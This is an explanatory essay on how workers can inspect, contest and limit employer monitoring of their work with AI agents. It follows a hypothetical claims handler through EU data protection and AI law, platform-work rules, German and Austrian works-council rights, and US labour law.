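Contestability would let Ines use such a relationship. Almada (2019), in *Human intervention in automated decision-making*, finds that the scope of the right to human intervention in modern data protection laws is uncertain. The right might cover only decisions that no human takes part in, or every decision that automated processing effectively shapes. On the narrow reading, Ines would probably have no protection, since a manager formally decides what her flags mean. Even a clear right may fail because people lack the information to use it or because the human who intervenes is biased.

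Almada therefore argues that developers should treat contestability as a requirement at every stage of a system's life. At a minimum, according to a passage quoted in *Designing for Contestation* (2021), the system should let users and third parties effectively seek human intervention. Including third parties matters at work because a union could then act for Ines.

*The Right to Contest AI* (Kaminski and Urban, 2021) argues that the United States should give individuals a right to contest AI decisions, in addition to regulating AI systems as a whole. It classifies such rights along two axes, from precise rules to open standards and from guaranteeing a procedure to guaranteeing a result. At Ines's company, a precise procedural rule could give her fourteen days to object and her employer ten days to reply, while an open procedural standard might promise only a fair hearing. A precise rule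 about the result could keep flags based on timing alone out of appraisals, and an open standard about the result could entitle her to have any misleading flag removed.

Precise rules are easier for a worker to enforce than open standards, but also easier for an employer to satisfy on paper. Open standards can cover situations nobody foresaw, though the employer is usually the first to interpret them.

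Kaminski and Urban study four existing procedures, including the US law that lets credit card holders withhold a disputed amount while the card issuer investigates. Employers could similarly keep a disputed monitoring flag out of a worker's personnel file until someone has reviewed it. Otherwise, the flag could lower her bonus before she wins her appeal.

### One flag under a framework for contestable AI

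Ines can use such rights only if the software and the people around it can respond to an objection. Alfrink and colleagues reviewed research published from 2016 to 2021 and identified five features that make an AI system open to challenge: built-in safeguards, interactive control, explanations, human review on request, and tools for outside scrutiny. Among the documents they examined, Shi and DiFranzo found a clear way to challenge an action only in this review. Each feature would affect what happens to the flag on Ines's approval.

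Built-in safeguards limit what the monitor can do alone. Alfrink and colleagues describe a second automated system, outside the organisation, that checks the first one's decisions and sends any disagreement to a person. A simpler safeguard would stop the monitor from passing on any flag based only on timing.

With interactive control, Ines could see the flag before her manager did and add that she had phoned the claimant and read the plumber's report on paper. Alfrink and colleagues intend this feature mainly for a system's operators, but they accept that in some cases the people being evaluated could use it too.

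An explanation would include the data the monitor used, the rule it applied and the version of the model that was running, so that someone else could reproduce the result. It would also have to justify the rule, because "Approved in 44 seconds, limit 60" describes how the flag arose, but Ines needs to know why her employer thinks a minute separates careful approvals from careless ones. The software could even let her add the phone call to the data to see whether the flag disappears.

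Human review lets a worker ask a person to reconsider a monitor's flag. The reviewer needs the authority to withdraw the flag and more information than the monitor supplied, or the review will repeat the monitor's conclusion. Alfrink and colleagues also want a real exchange of arguments, so a form that returns "request denied" is not enough.

Tools for outside scrutiny are for people who question the whole system. A union or an auditor could use them to find out how the employer chose the one-minute limit, how often reviewers withdraw flags, and whether some teams get more flags than others.

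An employer that added these safeguards only after complaints would still have built the wrong monitor. Alfrink and colleagues therefore add six practices for developing and running a system, including checks before and after launch, training, and third-party oversight. The most demanding practice, which they call "agonistic", brings affected people into the design process to argue over how the system represents them. Claims handlers, for example, would probably have used that process to explain that they read reports on paper.

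The framework is based on a small number of academic papers, many of which did not test their proposals in practice. *Explainable AI Systems Must Be Contestable* (2025) proposes a scale for measuring contestability, based on more than twenty quantitative criteria. A high score would not show how often people who object get a wrong result changed, which researchers have to find out by experiment.

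### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for cases where an automated system fails and the nearest human takes the blame, despite having little control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs force in a crash to protect the people inside, whereas a moral crumple zone protects the reputation of the technology and of the organisation behind it. One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Operators received much of the blame, although a light on the control panel had misled them. It showed that a valve had received the signal to close, but the valve had stuck open.

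Ines could end up in a similar position if the agent overlooks one sentence about a burst pipe in a thirty-page file and drafts a refusal, and she approves it with eleven claims still to do before lunch. The trace would contain her name, the time and her click, but not the decisions to give her that many claims and to use a model that reads scanned documents badly, because managers and engineers made those decisions weeks earlier and elsewhere.

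Bovens's view that individuals should answer for their own contributions is fair only if the forum can see everyone's contribution, but traces record the operator's far more completely than anyone else's.

An investigator can examine how much control Ines really had, including whether she saw the whole file or only a summary and whether she could slow down without a penalty. Sometimes the investigator will find that she had enough time and information but was careless, and then the crumple zone is no defence. But the investigator can tell only if the employer also records the conditions she worked under, including what the screen displayed and how many claims were waiting.

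Warnings alone may make matters worse. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to make overseers aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output. *Automation bias in the AI Act* criticises this focus on providers for not adequately addressing design and context as causes of the bias. A warning on Ines's screen would not reduce her number of claims, and after a mistake her employer could point out that it had warned her.

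Elish drew the concept from accidents, which are good evidence that the pattern occurs but not of how common it is in offices that use AI agents.

### The burden of appealing

A right to appeal can give the weaker party more work. A monitor can flag a worker almost instantly, but if she needs twenty minutes to answer each flag, answering forty will take her more than thirteen hours, and she will be arguing with the employer that pays her. Even people in easier positions often don't appeal. *Designing for Contestation* cites a survey of social-media users in which 245 had chosen not to, some because they did not know how and others because they expected no response.

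Collective rights answer much of this objection. If staff representatives persuade the employer to drop the one-minute rule, all forty flags disappear, along with everyone else's. Atkinson and Collins (2024), in *Algorithmic Management and a New Generation of Rights at Work*, propose trained Technology Representatives for British workplaces and an individual right to contest any decision. The training matters because, in a union survey they cite, only 21% of workers were confident that they or their union could effectively challenge algorithmic decisions. They also want the companies that develop algorithmic management tools to share liability, since workers have no direct relationship with an outside supplier.

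Representatives can settle whether timing is a fair measure, but only Ines can say that she phoned the claimant, and her slower colleagues may be happy with the rule. She therefore still needs an individual right to challenge a flag. The employer could make that right less of a burden by letting each flag lapse unless a person confirms it within two weeks, so that the employer would have to show the flag was justified.

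### Disclosure and evasion

Security teams may object that a monitor stops working once people know how it works. They are right about deliberate wrongdoing. An employee planning to copy customer records with an agent's help could stay below the alert threshold if they knew what it was.

The objection is much weaker for measures of ordinary work. If Ines can defeat the one-minute rule by waiting another sixteen seconds, the rule was already a poor measure of her work. Secrecy does not stop people from adapting either. Atkinson and Collins describe workers who guess what an algorithm rewards and change their behaviour to match.

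An employer can tell everyone that the monitor exists, what it records, who reads the results and how to object. It can show the exact detection rules only to staff representatives or an outside auditor, who promise to keep them confidential. This fits Bovens's definition of accountability, which requires a forum but not a public one. An employer might also use a cryptographic zero-knowledge proof to show, without revealing a rule, that it had applied the same rule to every employee, though the proof would not show that the rule was sensible.

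Confidential access does not fully solve the problem for Ines, because she cannot challenge a flag without knowing the reason for it. Each explanation reveals a little of the rule, and after forty flags her whole department would know that the limit is a minute. When a flag could lead to someone losing their job, a full explanation still seems justified, even if the employer has to change the rule afterwards.

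### Complete logs and limited access

Investigators have good reason to collect a great deal and keep it for a while, because nobody knows in advance which entry will explain an incident, but this does not require giving many people access. An employer can combine purpose limits with role-based access, where a person's job determines what they can open. The software would log each request to open a session and check it against a list of permitted purposes, and staff representatives would review the log every few months.

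Published descriptions of agents seldom discuss privacy or surveillance clearly. Shi and DiFranzo found that only 9 of their 63 documents clearly addressed either.

Access rules last only while the people who can change them have a reason not to. An administrator could quickly add "appraisal" to the list of permitted purposes, so any change should require the agreement of someone outside the chain of command. Deleting the records is more reliable, because a later manager cannot reverse it.

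Employers can also store some entries separately from the start. To prove that a person approved a payment before it went out, the employer needs only the time of the approval. Adding the time Ines opened the draft lets the employer calculate how long she spent reading it. The employer could store the opening time separately, look at it only if a claimant complains, and delete it once the deadline for complaints has passed.

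## European Union law on monitoring and automated management

In the European Union, three laws come closest to requiring employers to store the opening time separately and delete it on schedule. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has covered almost all handling of personal data since 2018. The AI Act regulates AI systems according to the risk they pose. The Platform Work Directive protects people who get work through companies such as Uber and Deliveroo. The GDPR and the AI Act are regulations, which apply directly in every member state. A directive requires member states to pass their own laws, so workers usually cannot enforce it against a private company until their country has done so.

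### The GDPR and an agent's trace

The GDPR protects any information that relates to an identifiable person. It covers Ines's trace, including the 44 seconds, because her login connects the trace to her. Replacing her name with "User" doesn't change this as long as somebody at the company can restore her name.

Article 15 is her main tool for inspecting the monitoring. She can ask her employer for a free copy of the data it holds about her, and ask why it uses the data, which recipients or kinds of recipient get it, and how long it plans to keep it. A flag beside her name is personal data, so the copy should include it. The employer has a month to answer, or up to three if the request is complex. It may black out details about claimants and colleagues, and a vendor may argue that the monitor's detection rules are a trade secret.

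Ines can get only the data her employer still holds, which may be the flags without the traces behind them. Petra can use Article 15 to find the entry that marks her call notes as incomplete, but only if she thinks to ask. Employers must tell staff what data they collect and why, but a general notice about "security logging" is unlikely to make Petra suspect that an agent had assessed her notes.

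The GDPR's most important limit is purpose limitation, in Article 5. Article 6(4) lists what an employer must consider before it reuses data for a new purpose, including the link between the two purposes, the context in which it collected the data, how sensitive the data are, the consequences for the person, and safeguards such as encryption. Suppose Ines's employer told staff that it keeps traces to find faults in the agent. Using the 44 seconds to cut her bonus would fail most of this test, because she had no reason to expect it and would lose money. Using her corrections to teach the agent to read plumbers' reports would pass much more easily.

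An employer can avoid the problem by announcing from the start that traces serve both security and performance management. It must justify each purpose separately and collect no more data than each one needs. Many employers rely on "legitimate interests", a legal ground that requires them to weigh their own interests against the worker's. Consent rarely works as a ground. In the University of Oxford policy brief *Regulating AI at Work*, Adams-Prassl quotes guidance that employees are "almost never in a position to freely give, refuse or revoke consent". Ines's remark about her migraine has stronger protection, because Article 9 prohibits the processing of health data outside a list of exceptions. None of them obviously covers a remark that a claims agent happened to store.

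Ines might challenge the result under Article 22, which gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and significantly affect them. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Where an employer relies on the contract or on consent, the worker can still demand that a person intervene, give her own view and contest the decision. A dismissal by software alone would clearly fall under Article 22. The employer could reply that Ines's manager made the decision, but the EU's Court of Justice weakened that defence in its *SCHUFA* judgment. As Adams-Prassl summarises it, a decision can still count as automated when the person who makes it draws strongly on an automated output. A manager who lowers Ines's rating because of forty flags, without opening a single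 claim, might fit that description, but one who talks to her first probably would not.

Some lesser-known rights may be more useful to her. Article 16 lets people correct inaccurate data and complete incomplete data, including by adding a statement. The 44-second figure is accurate, but Ines could add a note about the work she did outside the agent. If the employer relies on legitimate interests, she can also object under Article 21, and the employer must stop using the data unless it can show compelling reasons to continue. These rights are more effective for facts than for conclusions, and Adams-Prassl lists inferences and inaccurate processing among the gaps in data protection law.

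Article 35 of the GDPR requires an employer to carry out an impact assessment before it starts processing data in a way that is likely to put people at high risk. The employer must describe the processing, explain why it is necessary and proportionate, and set out how it will reduce the risks. It must review the assessment when the risk changes, such as when a manager first gets a login to the security team's dashboard. It must also ask affected people or their representatives for their views "where appropriate", but the employer decides when that is. The GDPR does not require it to publish the assessment or show it to Ines.

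Article 88 of the GDPR lets member states add stricter or more specific rules on employees' data, through laws or collective agreements, so protection against workplace monitoring varies by country.

### When a monitor for agents counts as high-risk

Most of the AI Act's duties apply to high-risk systems, and point 4 of Annex III lists those used in employment. Besides recruitment tools, the list covers AI systems intended for deciding on working conditions, promotion or dismissal, allocating tasks according to people's behaviour or traits, or monitoring and evaluating workers' performance and behaviour. The reason given in Recital 57, as reproduced by the consultancy DATUREX, is that such monitoring may undermine workers' rights to data protection and privacy.

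The vendor of an agent monitor can argue that its product evaluates agents, and that workers appear in it only because they type the instructions. Whether this argument succeeds depends on the product's intended purpose, which the Act defines as the use the provider intends, as specified in its instructions for use, promotional or sales materials and statements, and technical documentation. The full definition is in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke. If a vendor's manual mentions only security but its sales team demonstrates a ranking of operators, the product probably falls under point 4.

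A system's ability to rank operators makes it high-risk only if the provider intends that use. A provider can claim an exemption under Article 6(3) if its system poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs a narrow procedural task. But systems that profile people never qualify, and profiling includes the automated evaluation of someone's performance at work.

Under Article 25 of the AI Act, a company that changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties, which include risk management and technical documentation. An employer that used Anthropic's smart reports to evaluate individuals, against the vendor's advice, might take on those duties, although it is debatable whether using a product against its instructions changes its intended purpose.

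| Tool at Ines's company | Does point 4 cover it? |
|---|---|
| A monitor that the vendor sells to stop agents leaking data, with flags that only security staff read | Probably not |
| A monitor with a ranking of operators that the vendor built in and advertises | Yes |
| An agent monitor whose flags a manager copies into appraisals, against the vendor's instructions | Arguably, and the employer may then have the provider's duties |
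| A fixed rule that marks every approval under 60 seconds | Probably not, because it may not be AI |

The AI Act applies to systems that infer from their input how to generate an output. The fixed rule only compares two times, so it infers nothing. Adams-Prassl also warns that some algorithmic management tools fall outside the legal definition of AI. Ines might therefore have more protection under the AI Act if a language model assessed the whole session than if a simple timer flagged her. The GDPR applies in both cases.

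Ines's claims agent is probably not high-risk either. The insurance entry in Annex III covers risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance, whereas she handles claims for damaged kitchen floors. The AI Act's logging rules are therefore probably not a reason for her employer to log everything she types to the agent, though it may have other good reasons.

### What the AI Act gives workers, and when

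Most of these duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation of 8 July 2026, postponed the rules for Annex III systems, including those used in employment, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. It also postponed the rules for AI in products that have their own EU safety laws, from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Until December 2027, the AI Act does not require employers to tell staff about a monitoring system, even if they accept that it is high-risk.

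From that date, the Act's automatic logging rule for high-risk systems, in Article 12, will apply. According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, an online copy of the employer's duties, employers must keep the logs for at least six months, unless other laws, particularly data protection law, provide otherwise. If the monitor itself is high-risk, its logs could help Ines show when it read her session and what it did. But the six-month minimum may also keep information about her on file for longer than she would like, which would make the monitoring harder for her to limit.

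Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can understand the systems' limits, override their output and stop them. Article 26 requires employers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. At Ines's company, the overseers would be the analyst and the manager who read the flags. If they do the job badly, Ines can complain to the national market surveillance authority, but neither article entitles her to have a particular flag reviewed.

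Article 26(7) of the EU AI Act requires employers to inform workers' representatives and affected workers before using a high-risk AI system on them at work. If the system helps to make decisions about people, Article 26(11) requires the employer to tell those people that they are subject to it. Neither paragraph requires the employer to explain what the system looks for or who reads what it flags. Under recital 92, this notice does not replace any duty to consult staff under other laws (Mishcon de Reya, *Recital 92*).

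Pape (2026) writes in *Towards a quality jobs act*, a briefing for members of the European Parliament, that the AI Act "only requires employers to inform workers" and to ensure human oversight. This omits employers' duties to keep logs, follow the instructions for use and report serious incidents. But those duties mostly serve vendors and authorities, so the briefing is about right on what workers get directly.

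Article 86 is the closest the AI Act comes to a right of challenge. A worker can ask for a clear explanation of a high-risk system's role in a decision, and of the decision's main elements, if a manager relied on the system's output, the decision significantly affects her, and she believes it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. This applies even if a person made the decision, so it could cover an appraisal that falls outside Article 22 of the GDPR. Article 86 does not entitle her to a new decision. It depends on the postponed classification of high-risk systems, so it presumably will not apply until December 2027 either.

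Since February 2025, the AI Act has banned employers from using AI systems to infer workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. But it defines an emotion recognition system as one that works from biometric data, such as facial images. A monitor that read "Sorry, slow today, migraine again" and labelled Ines as demoralised would be using text, so the ban probably would not apply.

### The Platform Work Directive

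The Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, avoids some of these problems because it defines systems by how they are used. It covers any electronic system that a platform uses to monitor, supervise or evaluate people's work, or that supports this, whatever its vendor intended and whether or not it contains AI. A security tool would count if a manager used it to rank people, and a 60-second timer would also count.

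Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026) notes that the Directive extends beyond drivers and couriers to cleaning, care work and translation. Suppose Marek translates insurance letters through an online platform, which gives him an AI agent to write first drafts and flags any draft he approves in under a minute. He does much the same work as Ines, and his country has put the Directive into national law.

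Article 7 of the Platform Work Directive prohibits a platform's automated systems from processing data on a worker's emotional or psychological state or private conversations, collecting data while the worker is not working or offering to work, or predicting whether the worker will join a union. The systems also may not infer the worker's health, religion, political opinions or migration status. Unlike the AI Act's ban on emotion recognition, these limits also cover inferences from text.

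Article 9 entitles Marek to a written document about the monitoring by his first working day and again before any significant change. The document must state which data and actions the platform monitors, why, and who receives the results. If the flags feed into decisions about him, it must also give the main criteria and their relative importance. These criteria would presumably include the one-minute limit.

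Articles 10 and 11 cover the oversight of automated decisions and how workers can challenge them. The platform must evaluate the effects of these decisions at least every two years, and workers' representatives must take part. Its overseers must have the authority to override the system. Dnews' *Υποχρεωτικός ανθρώπινος έλεγχος στις ψηφιακές πλατφόρμες*, a Greek article on the coming national law, emphasises that the platform may not dismiss or discipline them for doing this work. The AI Act gives an employer's overseers no such protection. Only a person may decide to restrict, suspend or close Marek's account. He must receive written reasons by the time the decision takes effect, and he can discuss the facts with a contact person.

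Marek can also ask for a review, and the platform must send a reasoned written reply within two weeks. If the decision violated his rights, the platform must correct it or, where that is impossible, pay compensation. If Marek requests a review on 5 March, he should have a reply by 19 March. If Ines asks her employer for her data on the same day, she may wait until 5 April, or until 5 June if her employer calls the request complex. She will then have only the data and will still need to build her argument from it.

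Under Article 13, representatives of platform workers can bring in an expert of their choice when the platform consults them about such systems. If the platform has more than 250 workers in the country, it must pay the expert, provided the cost is proportionate. This right covers only people whom the law treats as employees. The rules on data limits, disclosure and review also protect the genuinely self-employed, so a freelance translator can have more specific rights against a monitor than a claims handler with a permanent contract.

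### A missed deadline, and the workers outside

Only four member states met the 2 December 2026 deadline for putting the Directive into national law (Stawiska, 2026, *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery*). According to 444's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (2026), a Hungarian summary of the same reporting, the four were Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia. Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had put parts of the Directive into law.

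Human Rights Watch found in late November that eight governments, including Germany's, had not yet published a draft law to implement the directive. The European Commission can take late governments to the Court of Justice, which fined Germany €34 million in 2025 over another overdue directive. Europinione's *Quattro paesi ue hanno implementato legge per proteggere lavoratori piattaforma* (2026) reports that Silvia Rainone of the European Trade Union Institute is less worried by the delay than by the risk that the Czech government might use the new law as a "Trojan horse" to weaken labour protections elsewhere.

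Even with full compliance, the Directive would not protect Ines, Tomas and Petra, because it covers only digital labour platforms and they are employed directly by an insurer. It also excludes a bank employee who supervises a payments agent and a programmer who runs coding agents for a software company. National laws may go further, but Germany was not planning to extend the rules beyond platform work, according to Eurofound's *Germany advances transposition of the EU Platform Work Directive* (2026).

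### Proposals to cover all workers

In 2023, Adams-Prassl and colleagues at Oxford published a blueprint for regulating algorithmic management in every kind of job. It proposed bans and limits on the reuse of data, and grouped human safeguards by when people step in. Representatives would have a say before an employer introduced a system, a person would decide any dismissal, workers could get a meaningful review afterwards, and impact assessments would cover the whole system.

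The team's brief of June 2026 turned these ideas into eight options.

| Option | Inspect, challenge or limit | What Ines would gain |
|---|---|---|
| Ban monitoring in some settings and for some purposes | Limit | No monitoring of private conversations or of talks with staff representatives |
| Allow fewer legal grounds and require proportionality | Limit | Her employer could no longer rely on consent or legitimate interests |
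| Notify every worker at least once a year | Inspect | She would learn the criteria, their weights and the vendor's name |
| Inform worker representatives | Inspect and challenge | They could obtain her data if she agreed, and sue on behalf of a group |
| Ban automated dismissal | Limit | A person would have to decide |
| Give a right to accurate decisions | Challenge | She could discuss a bad rating with someone competent and have errors corrected |
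| Consult representatives on buying and configuring systems | Challenge | They could question the one-minute limit before it took effect |
| Assess the impact every year | Inspect | The public could read a redacted version and her representatives the full one |

The right to accurate decisions would help Ines most with the 44 seconds, because it covers even decisions that software only supported. Restricting the legal grounds would disrupt employers more, because security logging would have to be strictly necessary to perform the employment contract, meet a legal obligation or protect someone's vital interests. Many current logs might fail that test.

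The brief's definition of algorithmic management may also leave a gap for agents. It covers information that an employer collects "with a view to" organising, monitoring, supervising or evaluating work, and the use of "that information" in decisions. If Ines's employer had collected her traces only to control the agent, then on a strict reading the definition would not cover a manager's use of them against her. A law modelled on it should therefore cover the use of any information, whatever the reason for collecting it.

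In December 2025, the European Parliament voted 451 to 45 to ask the Commission to propose a directive on algorithmic management. Parliament can request EU legislation but normally cannot introduce it. According to Pape, Parliament wanted rules on transparency, human oversight, data protection, and informing and consulting workers. Li Andersson, who chairs its employment committee, told Carolan that privacy was a "woefully insufficient" basis for digital rules at work. Andersson's example was Meta's plan to pool data on its employees' activity to train AI agents, which threatens workers even if nobody looks at any individual's data.

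Aloisi and De Stefano (2026) argue that a system can comply with data protection law and still set targets that put excessive pressure on staff. If Ines's employer disclosed the one-minute rule, timed her accurately and deleted the data promptly, she would still have eleven claims to finish before lunch. Their paper, *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table*, therefore calls for collective bargaining over how employers design and introduce such systems, independent human review, and a rule that keeps employers responsible for software they buy.

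The European Commission has committed to a law but has not settled its content. Agence Europe's *Algorithmic management at work, European Commission keeps its intentions vague* reports that the Commission told Parliament it would respond with a legislative act after consulting unions and employers. The Commission's *Commission opens second-phase consultation on Quality Jobs Act* (2026) lists the aims as making automated decisions more transparent and human-centred, and protecting employees from excessive monitoring. That consultation ran from 20 July to 28 September 2026. In early December the Commission was still preparing to present the Quality Jobs Act, according to Castania's *In Europa serve un lavoro di qualità*. DLA Piper's *The EU Quality Jobs Act* reports that the Commission had not confirmed whether to propose one directive or several separate laws.

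Employers' organisations argue that Europe already has enough rules. BusinessEurope (2026), which represents employers at EU level, listed ten EU laws that govern AI at work and suggested a tool that brings their requirements together. It called the Platform Work Directive "over-prescriptive" and unsuitable as a model, because the EU designed it for a very specific type of company. BDA (2026), the German employers' confederation, argued that new rules would fragment the law further and undermine an innovation-friendly AI policy.

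Of the ten laws listed, the Platform Work Directive does not cover Ines, and the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems will not apply until December 2027. Most of the others deal with matters such as working hours, leave, safety and discrimination. That leaves the GDPR as her main protection against the flag on her approval. BusinessEurope's suggested tool would help employers follow the existing rules, but it would not give Ines a review.

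Bitkom (2026), a German association of digital companies, argues more convincingly that large factories have planned shifts by computer for decades without endangering anyone, and that a broad law could impose new duties on this software. The Oxford definition would probably do so, since it includes information that employers collect to organise work. Bitkom wants rules that depend on a tool's intended use and on how severely it could harm workers. A law could meet much of this concern by placing its heaviest duties on software that times, scores or ranks individuals. But if the law relied on intended use alone, as the AI Act does, it would again fail to cover a monitor that a manager later uses to watch staff.

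Unions fear that the proposal will be too weak. In a statement published by industriAll Europe, the European Trade Union Confederation demanded binding rules and complained that the Commission often identified non-legislative measures as possible options. Governments disagree about whether a new initiative is needed, according to Agence Europe's *Quality jobs, Member States split on need for a new initiative*.

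Parliament and the national governments would have to agree on any proposal, and if it were a directive, each country would then need time to pass its own law. The Commission proposed the Platform Work Directive in December 2021, five years before the deadline for national laws, which most governments have just missed. At the same pace, a directive proposed in December 2026 would start to cover Ines at the end of 2031.

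## National laws, works councils and collective agreements

If Ines works in Germany, her works council can act long before 2031. The GDPR mainly gives her rights over data her employer already holds, and she has to exercise them herself. A works council can have codetermination, the legal right to approve or block certain employer decisions. With that right, the council can keep the monitor switched off until the employer agrees on what the monitor records, who reads the flags and what may happen to the people named in them.

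### Tools that could monitor staff

In Germany this power comes from section 87(1) no. 6 of the Works Constitution Act, which covers the introduction and use of technical devices "designed to monitor" employees' behaviour or performance. The Federal Labour Court has held since the 1970s that a device counts if it is objectively suited to monitoring staff, whatever the employer intends. An employer therefore cannot avoid the provision by saying it bought its monitor to control agents, though that argument can work under the AI Act, where much depends on what the provider intends.

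*KI in der Arbeitswelt* (2025), a position paper from the textile employers' association Südwesttextil, concludes that the provision covers every AI system that makes monitoring even theoretically possible.

An agent platform that stores traces by user easily meets the test, because software counts as a technical device and the platform stores Ines's work under her login. It meets the test even if no manager reads the trace and nobody ranks operators. The works council would also have a say over the 60-second timer, even though it contains no AI, and over the agent's remarks on Petra's call notes if the platform stores those remarks under her name.

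An employer that never receives such data may stay outside the rule. According to Südwesttextil, Hamburg's labour court refused codetermination in a case where staff used ChatGPT through private accounts. But few insurers would want claims files in private accounts, where their security teams would lose the traces they need.

If the two sides can't agree, a conciliation board decides. It has equal numbers from each side and a neutral chair, and its decision replaces the agreement. The board may approve the employer's monitor, but a labour court can order the employer to wait for that decision. Covington (2026), a law firm, warns that works councils' rights may significantly affect the timelines of AI projects. An employer in a hurry might agree to drop the timer so that it can introduce the agent a few months earlier.

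Codetermination covers a system's use as well as its introduction, so it also limits an employer's ability to use old records for a new purpose. If the employer has agreed that only security staff may open traces, it has to go back to the works council before giving Ines's manager access to them.

The provision covers little beyond monitoring, so the works council cannot use it to reduce the number of claims Ines has to settle. In *IT-Mitbestimmung und KI*, the law firm CMS names one other enforceable right that matters in negotiations over AI, on guidelines for selecting staff, and notes that the AI Act gives works councils no further rights. These rights help employees only if they have elected a works council. Fewer than one in ten eligible German workplaces have one, although most large ones do.

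### An expert at the employer's expense

The members of Ines's works council may be claims handlers who have never examined an AI monitor. Section 80(3) of the Act lets a works council bring in an outside expert if it needs one, at the employer's expense. The council and the employer must agree on the expert, the subject and the cost. Employers could once dispute the need for an expert, but since a 2021 reform the law presumes this need whenever a works council has to assess the introduction or use of AI. If the two sides disagree about the person or the fee, a labour court decides.

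An expert could ask what share of flags reviewers had confirmed, because 98 out of 100 flags can be wrong even when a monitor appears reliable. The expert could also check whether the platform can store the time a draft was opened separately from the time it was approved. The presumption that a works council needs an expert applies only to AI, so an employer that used only the timer could still argue that its council didn't need one.

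### Austria's narrower but stronger veto

Austrian law provides no special right to an AI expert. According to University of Salzburg slides (2024), the Labour Constitution Act dates from 1974 and does not mention AI, though works councils have had rights over the automated processing of staff data since 1986.

In some cases, however, an Austrian works council has a stronger veto than a German one. ÖGB explains that an employer with a works council needs a works agreement for any monitoring that affects human dignity. Its examples are video surveillance, GPS tracking and recording people's performance through the tools they work with. The last example fairly describes Ines's trace. No conciliation board can override the works council on such monitoring, although a board can settle disputes over less intrusive processing of staff data.

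| | Germany | Austria |
|---|---|---|
| What gives the works council a say | The system could monitor behaviour or performance | The control touches human dignity |
| If the two sides cannot agree | A conciliation board decides | The employer may not introduce the control |
| Help with AI | The law presumes that the works council needs an expert | No special right |
| Workplaces without a works council | No codetermination | Each employee must consent |

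The Austrian test leaves more room for argument. An employer could say that a log for repairing agents affects nobody's dignity, but that claim would be harder to defend for a permanent record of one named person's every instruction and pause. The rule for workplaces without a works council relies on consent, which workers often find hard to refuse, so it protects them less than it appears to.

### What the agreements contain

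Works councils at Deutsche Telekom have already won several of the limits Ines would want. Portside's *‘Constantly Monitored’*, a press article from shortly after the 2023 Hollywood writers' strike, reports that the company may not use data from digital monitoring to discipline or dismiss individual workers. No algorithm may dismiss anyone without human involvement, and the company may not use AI to gather information such as employees' political opinions or sexual orientation. It may collect performance data only for groups of at least five.

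The ban on discipline would make the forty flags beside Ines's name useless in a warning letter, even if the timer was accurate. She would not have to appeal or prove that she had phoned the claimant. But if an employee used an agent to copy customer records, the employer would need other evidence to dismiss them, and the article mentions no exception for serious misconduct. A minimum group of five also does not stop a manager from comparing a team's totals before and after somebody joins.

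Portside reports a more limited version at some US call centres, where the Communications Workers of America, a telecoms and media union, has obtained a promise that managers will tell workers whenever they record calls and will use the recordings only for training. Ines's employer could apply the same rule to traces. Engineers could then use her corrections to improve the agent, and a trainer could show her how to write better instructions, but her manager could not use her corrections or instructions to rate her.

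Most of the detailed public texts on AI assistants and agents are templates, because German companies seldom publish their works agreements. *Muster Betriebsvereinbarung zur Nutzung von KI* (2026), a model agreement from the Bavarian business federation vbw, sets out a procedure for introducing AI systems and applies to everyone except senior executives. It uses the AI Act's definition of AI, which would include an agent and a language model that reads the agent's traces, but probably not the 60-second timer. A works council that signed it would need a separate agreement on the timer.

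Ruhr-Universität Bochum has published an annotated model agreement that is also meant for workplaces where management and works council have been in conflict. It argues that employers introduce AI more successfully when they cooperate with the works council. The metalworkers' union IG Metall offers works councils a guide to framework agreements, which set common rules for all of a company's AI systems. Bitkom's *Künstliche Intelligenz und Mitbestimmung* (2026) discusses when an agreement specific to AI is the right approach. A framework agreement suits agent software, which vendors update constantly, because the parties don't have to renegotiate after every release. But it may be too general to settle a detail like the one-minute limit. A template shows only what the organisation that published it would like employers and works councils to sign.

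### Workers with and without a union in the United States

In the United States, an employer's legal duty to discuss its monitor with workers depends mostly on whether they have a union. The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 requires most private employers to bargain with a union that represents their staff over pay, hours and working conditions. The National Labor Relations Board, which enforces the Act, decided in 1997 that this duty covers hidden cameras in the workplace. The duty plausibly also covers a monitor whose flags can lead to discipline.

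If Ines worked for an American insurer and had a union, the union could demand to bargain before the monitor started and ask how the employer chose the one-minute limit. It could also obtain her flags if it needed them for a grievance, a formal complaint under the contract that usually ends with a decision by an independent arbitrator. But if bargaining reached a deadlock, the employer could normally impose its final offer, whereas in Germany the conciliation board would decide. The union may also have given up the right to bargain by signing a contract that leaves decisions about technology to management.

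About 94% of private-sector workers do not belong to a union. The Act protects most of them when they act together, so the employer could not lawfully punish Ines and Petra for complaining jointly about the flags or comparing their flags in a group chat. But it would not have to answer them or show them anything. Virginia Doellgast, a Cornell professor of employment relations, told Portside's reporter that workers without a union have "no information rights". The Act usually would not protect a complaint that Ines made purely on her own behalf, and it excludes supervisors and independent contractors.

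In 2022 the general counsel of the US National Labor Relations Board proposed that monitoring be presumed unlawful if it would tend to stop employees from organising. A successor withdrew the proposal in 2025.

### California's four laws

California has now given some rights to workers without a union. On 30 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed four laws on technology at work, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026). The state's union federation sponsored two of them, SB 947 and SB 951, and the state's Chamber of Commerce opposed those two over compliance costs and possible penalties.

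SB 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act", matters most for agent monitoring. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), prohibits employers from relying solely on an automated decision system to discipline or dismiss someone. If an employer relies primarily on such a system, a person must corroborate the output, and the employer may not use it for the decision if that person finds it "inaccurate, incomplete, or misleading".

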